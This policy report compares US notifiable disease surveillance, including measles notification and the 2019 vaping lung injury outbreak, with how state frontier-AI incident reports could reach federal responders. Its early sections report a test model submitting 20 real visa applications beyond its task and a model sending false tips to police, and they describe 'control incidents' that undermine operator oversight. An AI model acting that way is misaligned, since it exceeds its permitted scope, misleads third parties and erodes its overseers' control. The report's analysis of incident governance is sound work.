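# Notifiable disease surveillance as a model for sending state AI incident reports to federal responders

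## How disease cases and AI incidents are reported in the United States

Public health authorities in the United States track cases of measles, rabies, plague and certain other diseases through notifiable disease surveillance. A doctor or laboratory that finds a case reports it to the state or local health department. The department removes information that identifies the patient and sends the remaining data to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency.

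Since January 2026, California has required the companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents to a state office. Laws in New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from January 2027. Nobody has yet settled how these reports should get from a state to a federal agency that could act on them. States have sent disease data to a federal agency for decades, so this report compares the two kinds of reporting.

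### From the clinic to the CDC

CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* divides the process into two steps. In case reporting, state law requires hospitals, clinicians and laboratories to send information about a patient to the health department. In case notification, the health department voluntarily sends de-identified data about some of those cases to the CDC. Federal law generally does not require doctors to report diseases such as measles to the CDC.

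The CDC runs the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS) with the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the association of the states' disease specialists. Each year the two bodies review the list of nationally notifiable conditions, which are those that states and the CDC have agreed the CDC should be notified of. The fungal infection *Candida auris* joined the list in 2019 and COVID-19 in April 2020. Listing a condition does not oblige states to report it. For example, CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* notes that some states do not make doctors report coccidioidomycosis (valley fever), a fungal disease of the lungs, and those states send the CDC nothing about it.

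Even when the law requires reporting, some cases go uncounted. A clinician who diagnoses plague will very likely report it, but a person with mild salmonellosis may never see a clinician. The resources and priorities of state officials also affect how complete the data are. The CDC lists 24 jurisdictions, including California and New York, whose 2019 figures may be incomplete because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

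Writers on AI policy often use "incident reporting" for everything that happens after something goes wrong, but this section distinguishes four terms. Reporting is the mandatory first step, in which a case or incident is reported to the state. Notification is the voluntary second step, in which the state informs a federal agency. Surveillance is the continuing collection and analysis of the records, which lets officials see an outbreak or trend that no single record would reveal. Response is the action that follows.

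Health departments receive case reports first and carry out most of the response to disease. They use the reports to control outbreaks, make sure patients get effective treatment, and offer testing and preventive care to people the patients may have exposed. The CDC uses notifications for less immediate purposes, such as recognising outbreaks, following shifts in disease patterns and deciding which control programmes to fund. A county nurse could still trace a measles patient's contacts if notifications to the CDC stopped for a week.

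### From the developer to a federal agency

The AI reporting chain starts with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models and falls under a state's frontier AI law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, covers "critical safety incidents", a short list of grave events that includes loss of control of a model causing death or injury. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. To this point, the process resembles disease case reporting, with a state statute, a defined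 event and a named office.

The resemblance ends there, because the NNDSS has no AI counterpart. Instead, the federal government has begun to build a channel for companies to report to it directly. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, declared that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called disclosure an obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Three federal agencies have since published voluntary practices that include channels for sharing incident information.

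The two chains compare as follows.

| | Disease case | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Clinician, hospital or laboratory | Frontier developer |
| Where the report goes | State or local health department | State office; in California, the Office of Emergency Services |
| What compels the report | State law | State law |
| What the state does next | Notifies the CDC, without the patient's identity | No established step |
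| What compels that step | Nothing; it is voluntary | Nothing |
| Who mostly responds | The health department | Depends on the incident, and often a federal agency |

A frontier developer has a much stronger motive than a doctor to stay silent about an incident, or to describe it as something less than reportable, because the developer is reporting on its own product, while a doctor who reports measles did not cause it. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a developer's frank account of what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

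The other difference is that disease reports can more easily omit identities. The CDC can do most of its work without knowing who the patient is, and states can share reports more easily once names are removed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers. With so few, a description of an incident may identify the company even if it leaves out the name. A federal agency trying to contain a misbehaving model would need to know which model it was anyway.

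### Who would have to act on an AI incident

A report has little value if it goes no further than an office that can't act on it. This is a small risk in disease surveillance, because the health department that receives the case report also has the nurses, laboratories and legal powers to respond. An emergency services office has experience with disasters, but no obvious way to examine a frontier model or find out whether a foreign state has stolen one.

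*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of academics and policy researchers, argues that incident reports should reach agencies with authority and expertise in the relevant field, and that those agencies need staff to read them. It cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost one federal agency billions of dollars over ten years. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours so that the agency could coordinate containment. The agency would also have the authority to gather information for an investigation and to require other providers to tighten their safety procedures.

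Two incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how hard it is to predict who should receive an incident report. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The people who most needed to know were the police officers who might have acted on the tip, but for about two months nobody was in a position to tell them.

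Most serious incidents would call for a more specialised federal responder, of which there are roughly five kinds.

- Cyber defence belongs mainly to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has already rehearsed with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, in an exercise that SecurityWeek described.
- Law enforcement, above all the Federal Bureau of Investigation, would investigate a person who had used a model to commit a crime.
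- Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could help to establish whether a foreign government was behind a theft or an attack.
- Biosecurity specialists, some of them at the CDC itself, would need to hear of a model that had helped somebody work on a dangerous pathogen.
- Model testers at CAISSI, the AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could try to reproduce a failure and check whether other companies' models share it.

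Model testers matter especially for what federal guidance of October 2026 calls a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A cyber defender may look for an intruder in such a case and find none, because the source of the trouble is the model. NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly wrote the guidance, which NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* dates to 16 October. The guidance gives companies somewhere to send information, but full federal intake would also need a named office with the authority and staff to receive a report, and procedures for passing it to whichever of these responders can act.

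### Earlier comparisons with public health

People who work on AI incidents have borrowed from public health before, but mostly from adverse event reporting rather than notifiable disease surveillance. In adverse event reporting, doctors, manufacturers or patients tell an authority about harm that follows the use of a product. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory panel, recommended it for AI in 2023, and Bommasani and colleagues, some of whom had written that recommendation, developed the idea in the California report. Their models include the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the CDC runs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They also draw on aviation safety and on CISA's cyber programmes.

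The vaccine system is a good precedent for learning about harms that no one predicted. It is less useful as a model for passing reports from states to the federal government, because reports of vaccine reactions go directly into a national system. Its record also suggests that a legal duty to report may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory, and they suggest that such systems work best for risks that the reporters themselves want fixed.

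Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed that Congress set up a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at NIST, modeled on existing systems that CISA funds or that the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration run. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), the widest survey so far, examines nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It does not cover notifiable disease. The closest industry it covers is pesticides, where reporting involves doctors, medical laboratories, most state governments and several federal agencies.

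Wei and Heim also found that reporting systems rarely manage to pursue both learning and accountability. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. This is a problem for AI incident reporting, because the state needs candour from the same companies whose compliance it has to police. Health departments have much less of this problem, because a case of measles is seldom evidence of wrongdoing by the clinician who reports it.

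Two papers from April 2026 apply public health methods to measuring AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the phases that health agencies use to describe an epidemic, so that experts can judge whether a type of AI harm is rare, expanding or endemic. Mengesha and colleagues borrow standard case definitions from epidemiology, along with the practice of separating exposure from the rate of harm. A rise in incidents may only mean that more people are using AI, or that newspapers have become more interested in it. Both papers deal with interpreting records that an analyst already has, and neither covers how a record gets from a state office to a federal one.

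CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raised a serious objection to relying on the states in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). It reviewed incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had led to missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare. It warned that relying on state initiatives would probably cause the same problems for AI, and recommended a framework with minimum requirements set by one central authority.

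The valley fever example suggests that the objection has some force for disease as well. Yet the CDC publishes national disease figures, provisional ones every week and final ones every year, compiled from what the states choose to send. Uniform definitions of what counts as a case of each disease do much to make those figures usable. States can evidently collect their own data and still produce comparable figures, at least where someone has worked to get them to agree. That work might be easier for AI than it was for disease, because only three states are involved and, as Sidhu and colleagues report, New York's law adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

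No published proposal appears to use the route from state health departments to the CDC as a model for AI incidents. The comparison is therefore untested, and it calls for caution because health departments and the CDC have worked together for generations, while the federal side of AI incident reporting is a few weeks old. Still, the disease system has at least partly solved the problem that AI reporting now faces, which is how to get information from states that have no duty to share it. The open questions are why health departments notify the CDC when no law requires it, and whether anything could lead states to share AI incident reports in the same way.

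## One measles case, from the clinic to the CDC

A single measles case shows why states notify the CDC. The disease spreads so easily that a health department has only a few days to protect the people a patient has exposed, and it often needs outside help.

Suppose a child in California develops a rash on a Monday and sees a doctor on Tuesday. Measles patients can infect others from four days before the rash appears until four days after, according to *Chapter 7*, the measles chapter of CDC's surveillance manual. The child has therefore been infectious since the previous Thursday and probably caught measles about two weeks before the rash.

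### The first report

California's regulations require a doctor who suspects measles to telephone the local health officer immediately, before the case is confirmed. Under the state's Health and Safety Code, failure to report is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of $50 to $1,000, up to 90 days in jail, or both.

Other states set their own deadlines. Maine's list, *Notifiable Diseases and Conditions*, requires immediate reports for some diseases, including anthrax and botulism, and allows 48 hours for others, including the tick-borne disease babesiosis. A county that receives the first report has to pass it on. The West Virginia Office of Epidemiology and Prevention Services, for example, tells local health departments to phone its on-call epidemiologist about any disease with a deadline of 24 hours or less.

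On the same Tuesday, the doctor swabs the child's nose or throat and takes a blood sample. A laboratory tests the swab for the virus's genetic material, which is easiest to find in the first three days of the rash. The blood test detects antibodies and may miss the infection during those three days, so the CDC recommends both tests.

The laboratory must also report a positive result, and much of this reporting is now automatic. Electronic laboratory reporting sends results to the health department, and electronic case reporting sends information from the patient's medical record. The CDC notes that electronic case reporting also lets the department reply to the hospital immediately about a possible outbreak. With both systems in place, the department may still learn of a case if a doctor forgets to call, but it may learn later, because a laboratory result arrives only after the test. The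 CDC therefore suggests that doctors who use commercial laboratories alert the health department themselves when they suspect measles.

### The investigation

The health department starts work on Tuesday, without waiting for the laboratory. The measles vaccine may protect people if they receive it within 72 hours of their first exposure, and an injection of ready-made antibodies may help for up to six days. For a baby sister first exposed on Thursday, the deadline for the vaccine passed on Sunday, before the rash appeared, and the deadline for antibodies is Wednesday. A friend first exposed on Sunday could still have the vaccine until Wednesday. The local department leads the response because no federal office could find these people in time from a weekly data file.

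Investigators ask where the child has been, who was there, and whether the family has recently travelled or met anyone with measles. They accept only dated, written records as proof of vaccination. A contact who cannot show immunity and is not treated in time may have to stay out of school until 21 days after the rash began in the school's last case. The department keeps looking for new cases until 42 days after the last patient's rash began.

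Suppose the swab comes back positive on Wednesday, within the 24 hours that the CDC's manual asks for. The department can now classify the case as confirmed, using a case definition that the states agreed on through the CSTE. A patient with the typical fever, rash and cough but no useful test result and no link to a confirmed case would count only as probable. The department also records whether the infection came from abroad. This matters nationally because a country loses its measles-free status if one chain of infection continues for 12 months.

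### From the state to the CDC

Once the state has confirmed the case, it has a deadline for telling the CDC. The CDC sorts the conditions on the national list into three classes by how quickly it wants to hear about them (CDC 2026).

| Class | First contact | Electronic notification | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Telephone call within 4 hours | By the next business day | Smallpox, SARS, plague if officials suspect a deliberate release |
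| Urgent | Telephone call within 24 hours | In the next scheduled transmission | Measles, polio, human rabies |
| Standard ("routinely notifiable") | None | Within the next reporting cycle | Lyme disease, salmonellosis, other cases of plague |

Measles is in the urgent class, so California should contact the CDC by Thursday. The protocol specifies a call to the CDC's Emergency Operations Center, but the measles manual and a CDC letter to health departments, *Measles Guidance for the Upcoming Travel Season*, give an email address. Either way, someone at the CDC hears about the child within a day of confirmation.

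The protocol also specifies how certain a state should be before it notifies. For measles, the CDC wants to be notified only of confirmed cases. For plague and botulism, it wants to be notified of every case before the state has classified it, accepting some false alarms in return for an earlier warning. Designers of an AI incident notification system would face the same choice and could also make it separately for each type of incident.

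The call alerts people who can help, but the case also has to enter the national data. Before sending the electronic record, the health department "de-identifies" it by removing the child's name and address. In *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2025), a filing that federal paperwork law requires, the CDC acknowledges that states remove most identifying information but that a date of birth, date of diagnosis and county could together identify a patient. The CDC also asks for a zip code but doesn't require one. In a rural county with one case of measles, a neighbour could probably work out who it was. The CDC therefore also relies on encryption, security rules and publishing only totals. States have evidently been willing to share records on those terms, which is encouraging for AI incidents, where anonymity is even harder to achieve.

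The state sends the record as a standard message so that the CDC's computers can read data from every state the same way. The CDC's *Monitoring the Occurrence and Spread of Diseases*, an older fact sheet, describes the main standards. HL7 sets the structure of the message, LOINC provides a common name for each laboratory test, and SNOMED provides common names for the results. The code 10140 identifies the disease as measles. States that do not want to build their own software for managing cases and sending these messages can use a system that the CDC developed.

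A state can test its messages on a CDC service before sending real ones. Real messages go to the CDC's Message Validation, Processing, and Provisioning System, which checks each one and passes the valid ones to the right disease programme. Every message must contain 12 basic data items. If one is missing, the system generates an error and the CDC cannot process the message. Further details about the patient's tests, vaccinations and illness are optional, so a state can take part without collecting everything the CDC would like. A dashboard shows the state which messages arrived and which failed.

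The child's record ends up with the CDC centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases, which handles measles and 22 other conditions. Health departments with automated systems send data at least once a week, so the full record may arrive several days after the telephone call. The centre encourages states to send provisional data before an investigation is complete, and each state reconciles its figures with the CDC's once a year.

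The public count moves a little faster. CDC counts the confirmed cases that states notify it of by noon on Thursday and publishes the national total on Friday (CDC, 2026). If California makes its call in time, the child could be in that total, four days after the rash. That is close to the fastest the system can work, since it assumes a prompt visit to the doctor and a laboratory result within a day.

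### What the state gets back

By Friday, the CDC may already have helped California in return. Its measles laboratory advises states on difficult cases and performs tests that few other laboratories offer. One of these tests distinguishes measles from a reaction to the measles vaccine, which gives up to 5 percent of recipients a rash. Health departments especially need this test during an outbreak, when many people have just been vaccinated, because ordinary antibody tests cannot tell the two apart.

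Laboratories must also send every sample that tests positive for the virus's genetic material to the CDC or a partner laboratory for genetic sequencing. Scientists can then compare the sequences to tell whether cases in California and Utah probably belong to the same outbreak, which California could not learn from its own samples alone.

The CDC also sends warnings to health departments and clinicians through the Health Alert Network, and uses the Epidemic Information Exchange, or Epi-X, to share outbreak news among health officials. In one advisory, the CDC told doctors nationwide to call their health department immediately about any suspected case of measles. In another notice, it passed on Texas officials' advice that babies aged 6 to 11 months in the affected counties get an early dose of vaccine. If the child took a flight while infectious, staff at the CDC's port health stations can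 help trace the other passengers.

In a large outbreak, a health department may also ask the CDC to send staff to help. Federal field staff normally come at a state's invitation, so a state official can report a case without worrying that federal investigators will arrive and take over.

The help states get in return is probably one of the main reasons they take part. A state that wants a specialised test or help with tracing passengers has to tell the CDC about the case anyway, so it gains little by withholding the notification. It also benefits from other states' notifications, because an outbreak in a neighbouring state may soon spread to it.

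The evidence for this is indirect, and states have other reasons to cooperate. All 60 jurisdictions that send data receive federal money for disease surveillance, and most have been sending data for so long that it is routine. But a grant for computer systems explains a weekly data file better than it explains a telephone call within 24 hours, which makes most sense if the caller expects something useful from the person who answers.

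The CDC's response to a batch of faulty polio vaccine in 1955 is an early example of the same exchange. According to CDC's *Chapter 23*, which covers the history of national surveillance, a baby in Chicago developed paralytic polio on 25 April, nine days after receiving a new vaccine. California reported five more cases the next day, all in children given the same manufacturer's vaccine. The Surgeon General asked the company to recall its vaccine on 27 April, and the CDC set up a polio surveillance unit on 28 April. State officials telephoned or telegraphed their cases to the unit, which mailed its first report on 1 May and another every day for five weeks.

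As more cases came in, the reports increasingly showed that only one company's vaccine was causing the problem. Other manufacturers could continue production, and the CDC believes that the country might otherwise have stopped making polio vaccine altogether. No state could have traced the problem to one company from its own few cases. The episode resembles an AI incident more than a measles case does, because the source was a commercial product and officials had to find out quickly whether other companies' products had the same fault.

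### Scale and cost

The CDC uses the same process to collect data on about 120 conditions. In its 2025 filing, the agency counts 60 jurisdictions that send this data: the 50 states, New York City, Washington DC, five territories and three Pacific nations in free association with the United States. More than 3,000 state and local agencies contribute, and nearly 3 million case reports reach the CDC each year, according to CSTE's *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*.

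Sending the data costs the jurisdictions little. The CDC estimates that together they spend 18,354 hours a year on it, which costs $925,468, or about $15,000 each. A state with an automated system spends about 20 minutes a week on its regular transmission and 75 hours a year reconciling its figures. Almost two thirds of the total hours go on modernising computer systems.

The federal government spends much more, about $55.6 million a year. Of this, $46.4 million goes to contractors who support the system and $5.4 million goes to the states through cooperative agreements. The federal cost is about $19 for each of the 3 million reports.

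These figures leave out the largest expense, finding and investigating the cases. The CDC's measles manual cites an estimate that health departments spent between $2.7 million and $5.3 million containing 16 measles outbreaks in 2011. Notification costs the states little because they have already collected the information for their own use. A state AI office that only filed the reports it received would have much less to pass on, even with a good connection to a federal agency.

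### How fast and how complete the data are

Many records have taken far longer to reach the CDC than the child's would. *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (Jajosky and Groseclose, 2004) measured the delay for seven diseases between 1999 and 2001. The median time from the start of illness to the report ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough. For meningococcal disease, the median delay after a laboratory result was 2 days in one state and 117 days in another.

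Jajosky and Groseclose also compared the delays with each disease's incubation period, as a rough guide to whether officials could act before the next round of infections. Only 4 percent of reports of salmonellosis cases with a known date of onset reached the CDC within one incubation period, while 62 percent did for hepatitis A, which incubates for about a month. They concluded that, for most of the diseases, the data arrived too late to help much with outbreaks that cross state lines.

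The study's figures may exaggerate the delays, because it left out the roughly one-quarter of records with a calculated delay of zero or less, and some of those were probably the fastest reports. The study also predates most of today's electronic reporting and did not include measles. Even so, it helps explain why the CDC wants a telephone call for urgent diseases. The weekly data file was designed for following trends, and an AI incident that needed a federal response within hours would also need a faster route.

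Incomplete reporting has been a problem for even longer. In surveys of Hagerstown, Maryland, in 1922 and 1923, investigators found 560 measles cases. Local health authorities had heard about 26 percent of them. During an urban outbreak in 1991, hospitals reported only about 45 percent of the measles patients they treated. The unreported patients had already seen a doctor, so the people legally required to report them had failed to do so.

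Automatic laboratory reports should have largely solved that problem, but they cannot help when a patient is never tested. *Hidden Burden of a Measles Outbreak Revealed by Genomic and Transmission Models* (Marye, Toth and colleagues, 2026) studies an outbreak that began in August 2025 in a close-knit community on the Utah-Arizona border. Many residents distrusted the government and avoided doctors. By the end of February 2026, the two states had confirmed 585 cases.

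The researchers estimated the true number of infections in two ways. They compared the genetic sequences of virus samples from about half of the confirmed cases. Sequences tend to vary more as a virus passes through more people, and the variation here implied about 1,800 to 2,050 infections. They also simulated the spread of measles through a community of 5,913 people, about half of them vaccinated, and obtained between 2,226 and 2,791 infections, depending on how much people isolated themselves. By these estimates, the states had confirmed only about 21 to 33 percent of infections.

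The exact share is uncertain. The genetic method's estimate ranged from about 1,050 to 3,900 infections, and the simulation's result depends heavily on the true number of unvaccinated residents. The community was also unusual, so its figures should not be applied to the whole country. But two methods using different data both found that most infections went unrecorded, even in states where laboratories report positive tests automatically. The AI equivalent would be an incident that a developer never detects, which a reporting deadline would not reveal.

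The CDC has some ways of noticing when data are missing. Its weekly tables use different codes for a state that submitted no cases, a state whose data the CDC could not obtain or process, and a state where the disease is not reportable. According to its measles manual, a health department that never finds an imported case should suspect that its surveillance is missing cases, because travellers regularly bring measles into the country. A state office that received no AI incident reports for a year would have similar reason to suspect that incidents were going unreported.

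### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

Measles has recently strained the whole system. The United States recorded 285 cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. According to *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026), the 2026 total had reached 6,943 by 3 December, and the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's measles elimination status on 17 November.

Notification has continued to work through this surge. The CDC publishes a count every week or so, compiled from 47 jurisdictions, and can link cases in different states to the same outbreak. By mid-April 2025, it had linked 654 of that year's first 800 cases to one outbreak across New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas (*Measles Update*, 2025). It had less information about the patients' vaccinations, partly because Texas needs people's explicit consent to add them to its immunisation registry.

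The counts are also too low, and not only in Utah and Arizona. The CDC's total excludes probable cases. In the south-western outbreak of 2025, fewer people agreed to be tested, so health departments struggled to link patients to a laboratory-confirmed case and could not count many of them as confirmed. Guidance from January 2026 now lets states interpret the rule on links more broadly while measles is spreading in a community. North Carolina's health department attached this guidance to its case definition in *Measles (Rubeola)* (2013). The guidance is optional, so two states may count similar patients differently.

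A dispute over measles deaths has exposed a different weakness. *How to define a measles death* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the CDC traditionally accepted the states' decisions about which deaths were due to measles. In September 2026 the CDC began using figures from the National Center for Health Statistics, which works from death certificates. It then listed no measles deaths for the year, although Pennsylvania had confirmed two, according to KFF Health News' *CDC Lists No Measles Deaths For 2026* (2026). By early December the CDC's figure had risen to 12, but state health departments had counted at least 15.

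The disagreement was about whose judgement should count, so better software would not have prevented it. The dispute could slow notification, because state officials have less reason to send information promptly if the CDC may set their findings aside. In December an organisation of disease trackers proposed a definition of a measles death and argued that state health officials should decide which deaths meet it, according to *State health officials should make the call on measles deaths* (Associated Press, 2026).

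## The 2019 vaping lung injuries and how states agree on case definitions

States can send the CDC comparable measles figures because they agreed long ago on what counts as a case. In the summer of 2019, they had to count cases of a severe lung injury in e-cigarette users before anyone had defined it. The injury later became known as EVALI (e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury). EVALI is a closer precedent than measles for a new kind of AI incident because it came from a commercial product, its cause was unknown at first, and it was not on the national list of notifiable conditions.

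### From five patients to a national definition

On 10 July 2019, Wisconsin's health department learned of five previously healthy adolescents who had been vaping and had severe lung injuries. Illinois received similar reports that month, and the two states began a coordinated investigation. *Pulmonary Illness Related to E-Cigarette Use in Illinois and Wisconsin* (Layden, Ghinai and colleagues, 2019) presented the early findings in September. *E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated Lung Injury Among Clusters of Patients Reporting* (Pray, Atti and colleagues, 2020) counts 105 cases in Wisconsin by the end of 2019.

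According to CDC (2019), Wisconsin's health department drafted its own case definition before national criteria existed. By 14 August it had used that definition to confirm 15 of 30 reported cases, and the other 15 were still under investigation. But other states could add their cases to Wisconsin's only if they applied the same definition. The CSTE formed a task force, which worked with the CDC and the affected states on an interim national definition dated 30 August. They also produced standard data collection forms and a shared database. All this took 51 days from the first report in Wisconsin.

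Schier, Meiman and colleagues published the case definition in *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use* (2019), while investigators were still looking for the cause. Twenty-five states had reported 215 possible cases to the CDC by 27 August. Most patients said they had vaped products containing THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but some reported vaping only nicotine. Investigators had found no brand or ingredient common to all the cases. They suspected a chemical cause, mainly because they had found no consistent sign of infection.

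The CDC could only encourage doctors to report possible cases to their health departments, and health departments to pass them on. States still joined quickly. The number that had reported cases rose from 25 in late August to 46 by 24 September, according to CDC (2019), and reached all 50 by early December. As with measles, states received help in return. CDC staff went to Illinois and Wisconsin to help investigate, and the FDA tested e-cigarette products that patients had used.

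### What counted as a case

The interim definition had two classes, confirmed and probable, which differed only in how they dealt with infection.

| Criterion | Confirmed case | Probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Vaping or "dabbing" in the 90 days before symptoms began | Same |
| Lung damage | Abnormal areas on a chest X-ray or CT scan | Same |
| Infection | Tests found none | Tests found an infection, or nobody ran the minimum tests, but the treating doctors believed that infection was not the only cause |
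| Other explanations | No plausible alternative in the medical record, such as heart disease or cancer | Same |

Dabbing means inhaling the vapour from a heated cannabis concentrate. The minimum tests were a panel for respiratory viruses and, where flu was likely, a flu test. If doctors had reason to test for anything else, such as the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, those results also had to be negative.

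No laboratory test could identify EVALI, so investigators had to recognise it largely by ruling out other illnesses. Patients coughed, struggled for breath and had shadows on their lung scans, much as people with pneumonia do. Doctors first diagnosed many of them with an infection and gave them antibiotics, which did not help. State investigators had to read the medical records and talk to the patient's doctors to classify a case.

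A definition of an AI control incident would need a similar exclusion. An agent hijacked by an intruder could do much the same damage as one that deletes files on its own initiative, so investigators would have to rule out an intruder before attributing the incident to the model. A probable class could then include incidents for which the developer kept incomplete logs.

Including probable cases nearly doubled the reported size of the EVALI outbreak. Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Product Use–Associated*, counted 1,401 confirmed and 1,267 probable cases among hospitalised patients by 14 January 2020. The CDC published the two classes as one number because their definitions were so similar, whereas for measles it publishes only confirmed cases.

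Some disease definitions have a third class, "suspected", for cases with weaker evidence. The EVALI definition did not, though the CDC called a case "possible" until the state had finished investigating it. A possible case could later become confirmed or probable, or be ruled out.

On 18 September, less than three weeks after the first version, the CDC issued a revised definition in *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019). It kept all four criteria and made only small changes, setting out the minimum tests as a numbered list and replacing "respiratory disease process" with "lung injury". It also included a note that the definition was for surveillance, not for diagnosing patients, and that the CDC might change it again. Doctors could therefore treat patients for EVALI whether or not they met the definition, and the CDC could revise it without affecting their care.

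### How the rules for counting changed the totals

The CDC's decisions about which cases to publish affected the national figures more than its changes to the wording.

| Date of count | Cases | Deaths | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2019 | More than 450 | 5 | Possible cases |
| 11 September 2019 | 380 | 6 | Confirmed and probable cases |
| 24 September 2019 | 805 | 12 | Confirmed and probable cases |
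| 4 December 2019 | 2,291 | 48 | Confirmed and probable cases in hospitalised patients |
| 18 February 2020 | 2,807 | 68 | Hospitalised patients and all deaths |

The first figure comes from CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Illness Associated with Using E-cigarette Products* (2019), a notice posted on a Friday night. The following Thursday, CDC (2019) announced the lower figure of 380. The number fell because CDC had stopped publishing possible cases and now included only those that states had classified under the new definition. The outbreak was still growing, and hospital admissions did not peak until the week of 15 September, so someone who took the two figures as a trend would have wrongly thought that it was shrinking.

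In December the CDC changed the rule again and limited the national count to patients who had been hospitalised or had died. This removed 175 patients from the total (CDC, 2019). Without the change, the count on 4 December would have been 2,466 instead of 2,291, about 8 percent higher.

The new rule made the states' figures easier to compare. But Chatham-Stephens, Roguski and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of Hospitalized and Nonhospitalized Patients in a Nationwide Outbreak of E-cigarette*, noted that some states looked only for hospitalised patients, and that some used their own forms instead of the national ones. Washington State's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Case Definition (CDC)* (2019) reproduced the CDC's criteria word for word under a note that the state was investigating only hospitalised cases. Two states could therefore adopt the same definition and still produce different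 counts, because only one was looking for milder cases.

AI incident counts could go wrong in the same way. If one state office asked developers about minor incidents and another waited for serious ones, their totals would not be comparable even with a shared definition. The offices would also have to agree on how actively to look for incidents, and clearly mark the date of any change in what they count.

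### Finding the cause

The first strong clue came from a state laboratory 11 days before the national definition existed. In August 2019, New York's Wadsworth Center began to receive vaping cartridges that doctors and poison centres had recovered from patients. Its chemists did not know what they were looking for, so they ran broad screens that could detect almost any organic compound. Duffy, Li and colleagues (2020) report in *Analysis of Cannabinoid-Containing Fluids in Illicit Vaping Cartridges Recovered from Pulmonary Injury* that vitamin E acetate, an oil common in skin creams, stood out. They found it in 64 percent of the cannabis fluids from the first ten patients whose cartridges they obtained.

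Illicit sellers were using the oil to dilute cannabis because it was cheap, thick and almost impossible for a customer to see. New York told the CDC, the FDA and many other states about it on 19 August by conference call and email.

Finding a chemical in a cartridge did not prove that it had injured anyone, so the CDC tested fluid from patients' lungs. In November, Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) reported in *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak of E-cigarette* that all 29 patients they tested, from ten states, had vitamin E acetate in their lung fluid. Researchers then checked whether healthy people had it too. In a larger study that December, they found it in 48 of 51 patients from 16 states and in none of 99 people without EVALI, according to CDC's *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-cigarette, or Vaping* (2020).

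When CDC published its final count on 25 February 2020, it called vitamin E acetate "a primary cause" of the injuries but could not rule out a contribution from other chemicals (CDC, 2020).

The comparison depended on agreement about who counted as a patient, and the definition's broad wording helped. If the CDC had acted on New York's tip and required evidence of vitamin E acetate in every case, all the patients would have had the substance by definition, and finding it in them would have proved nothing. Requiring that patients had vaped THC would have excluded those who reported vaping only nicotine. They made up 14 percent of the patients whose products investigators knew about. Some of them may have been mistaken or untruthful, since Blount and colleagues found traces of THC in the lungs of three people who denied using it, but other cases might have helped investigators find a second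 cause.

Krishnasamy and colleagues thought that the broad definition had probably included some people who did not have EVALI, because criteria loose enough to miss few real cases will also admit some false ones. The definition also required a history of vaping, so the count could not show whether people who did not vape were suffering the same injury.

Details from individual cases helped explain why the outbreak started so suddenly. Pray and colleagues studied eight Wisconsin patients in three groups of friends, all of whom had used THC cartridges from illicit dealers. Five had been using them for nine months or more, and none reported changing brand or supplier. Yet all eight fell ill between 18 June and 21 July. The researchers suspected that the contents of cartridges sold under the same brand names had changed shortly before June. Evidence from Minnesota supported this suspicion. Vitamin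 E acetate was in every THC cartridge that police seized in a September 2019 raid, but in none of the products they had seized in 2018.

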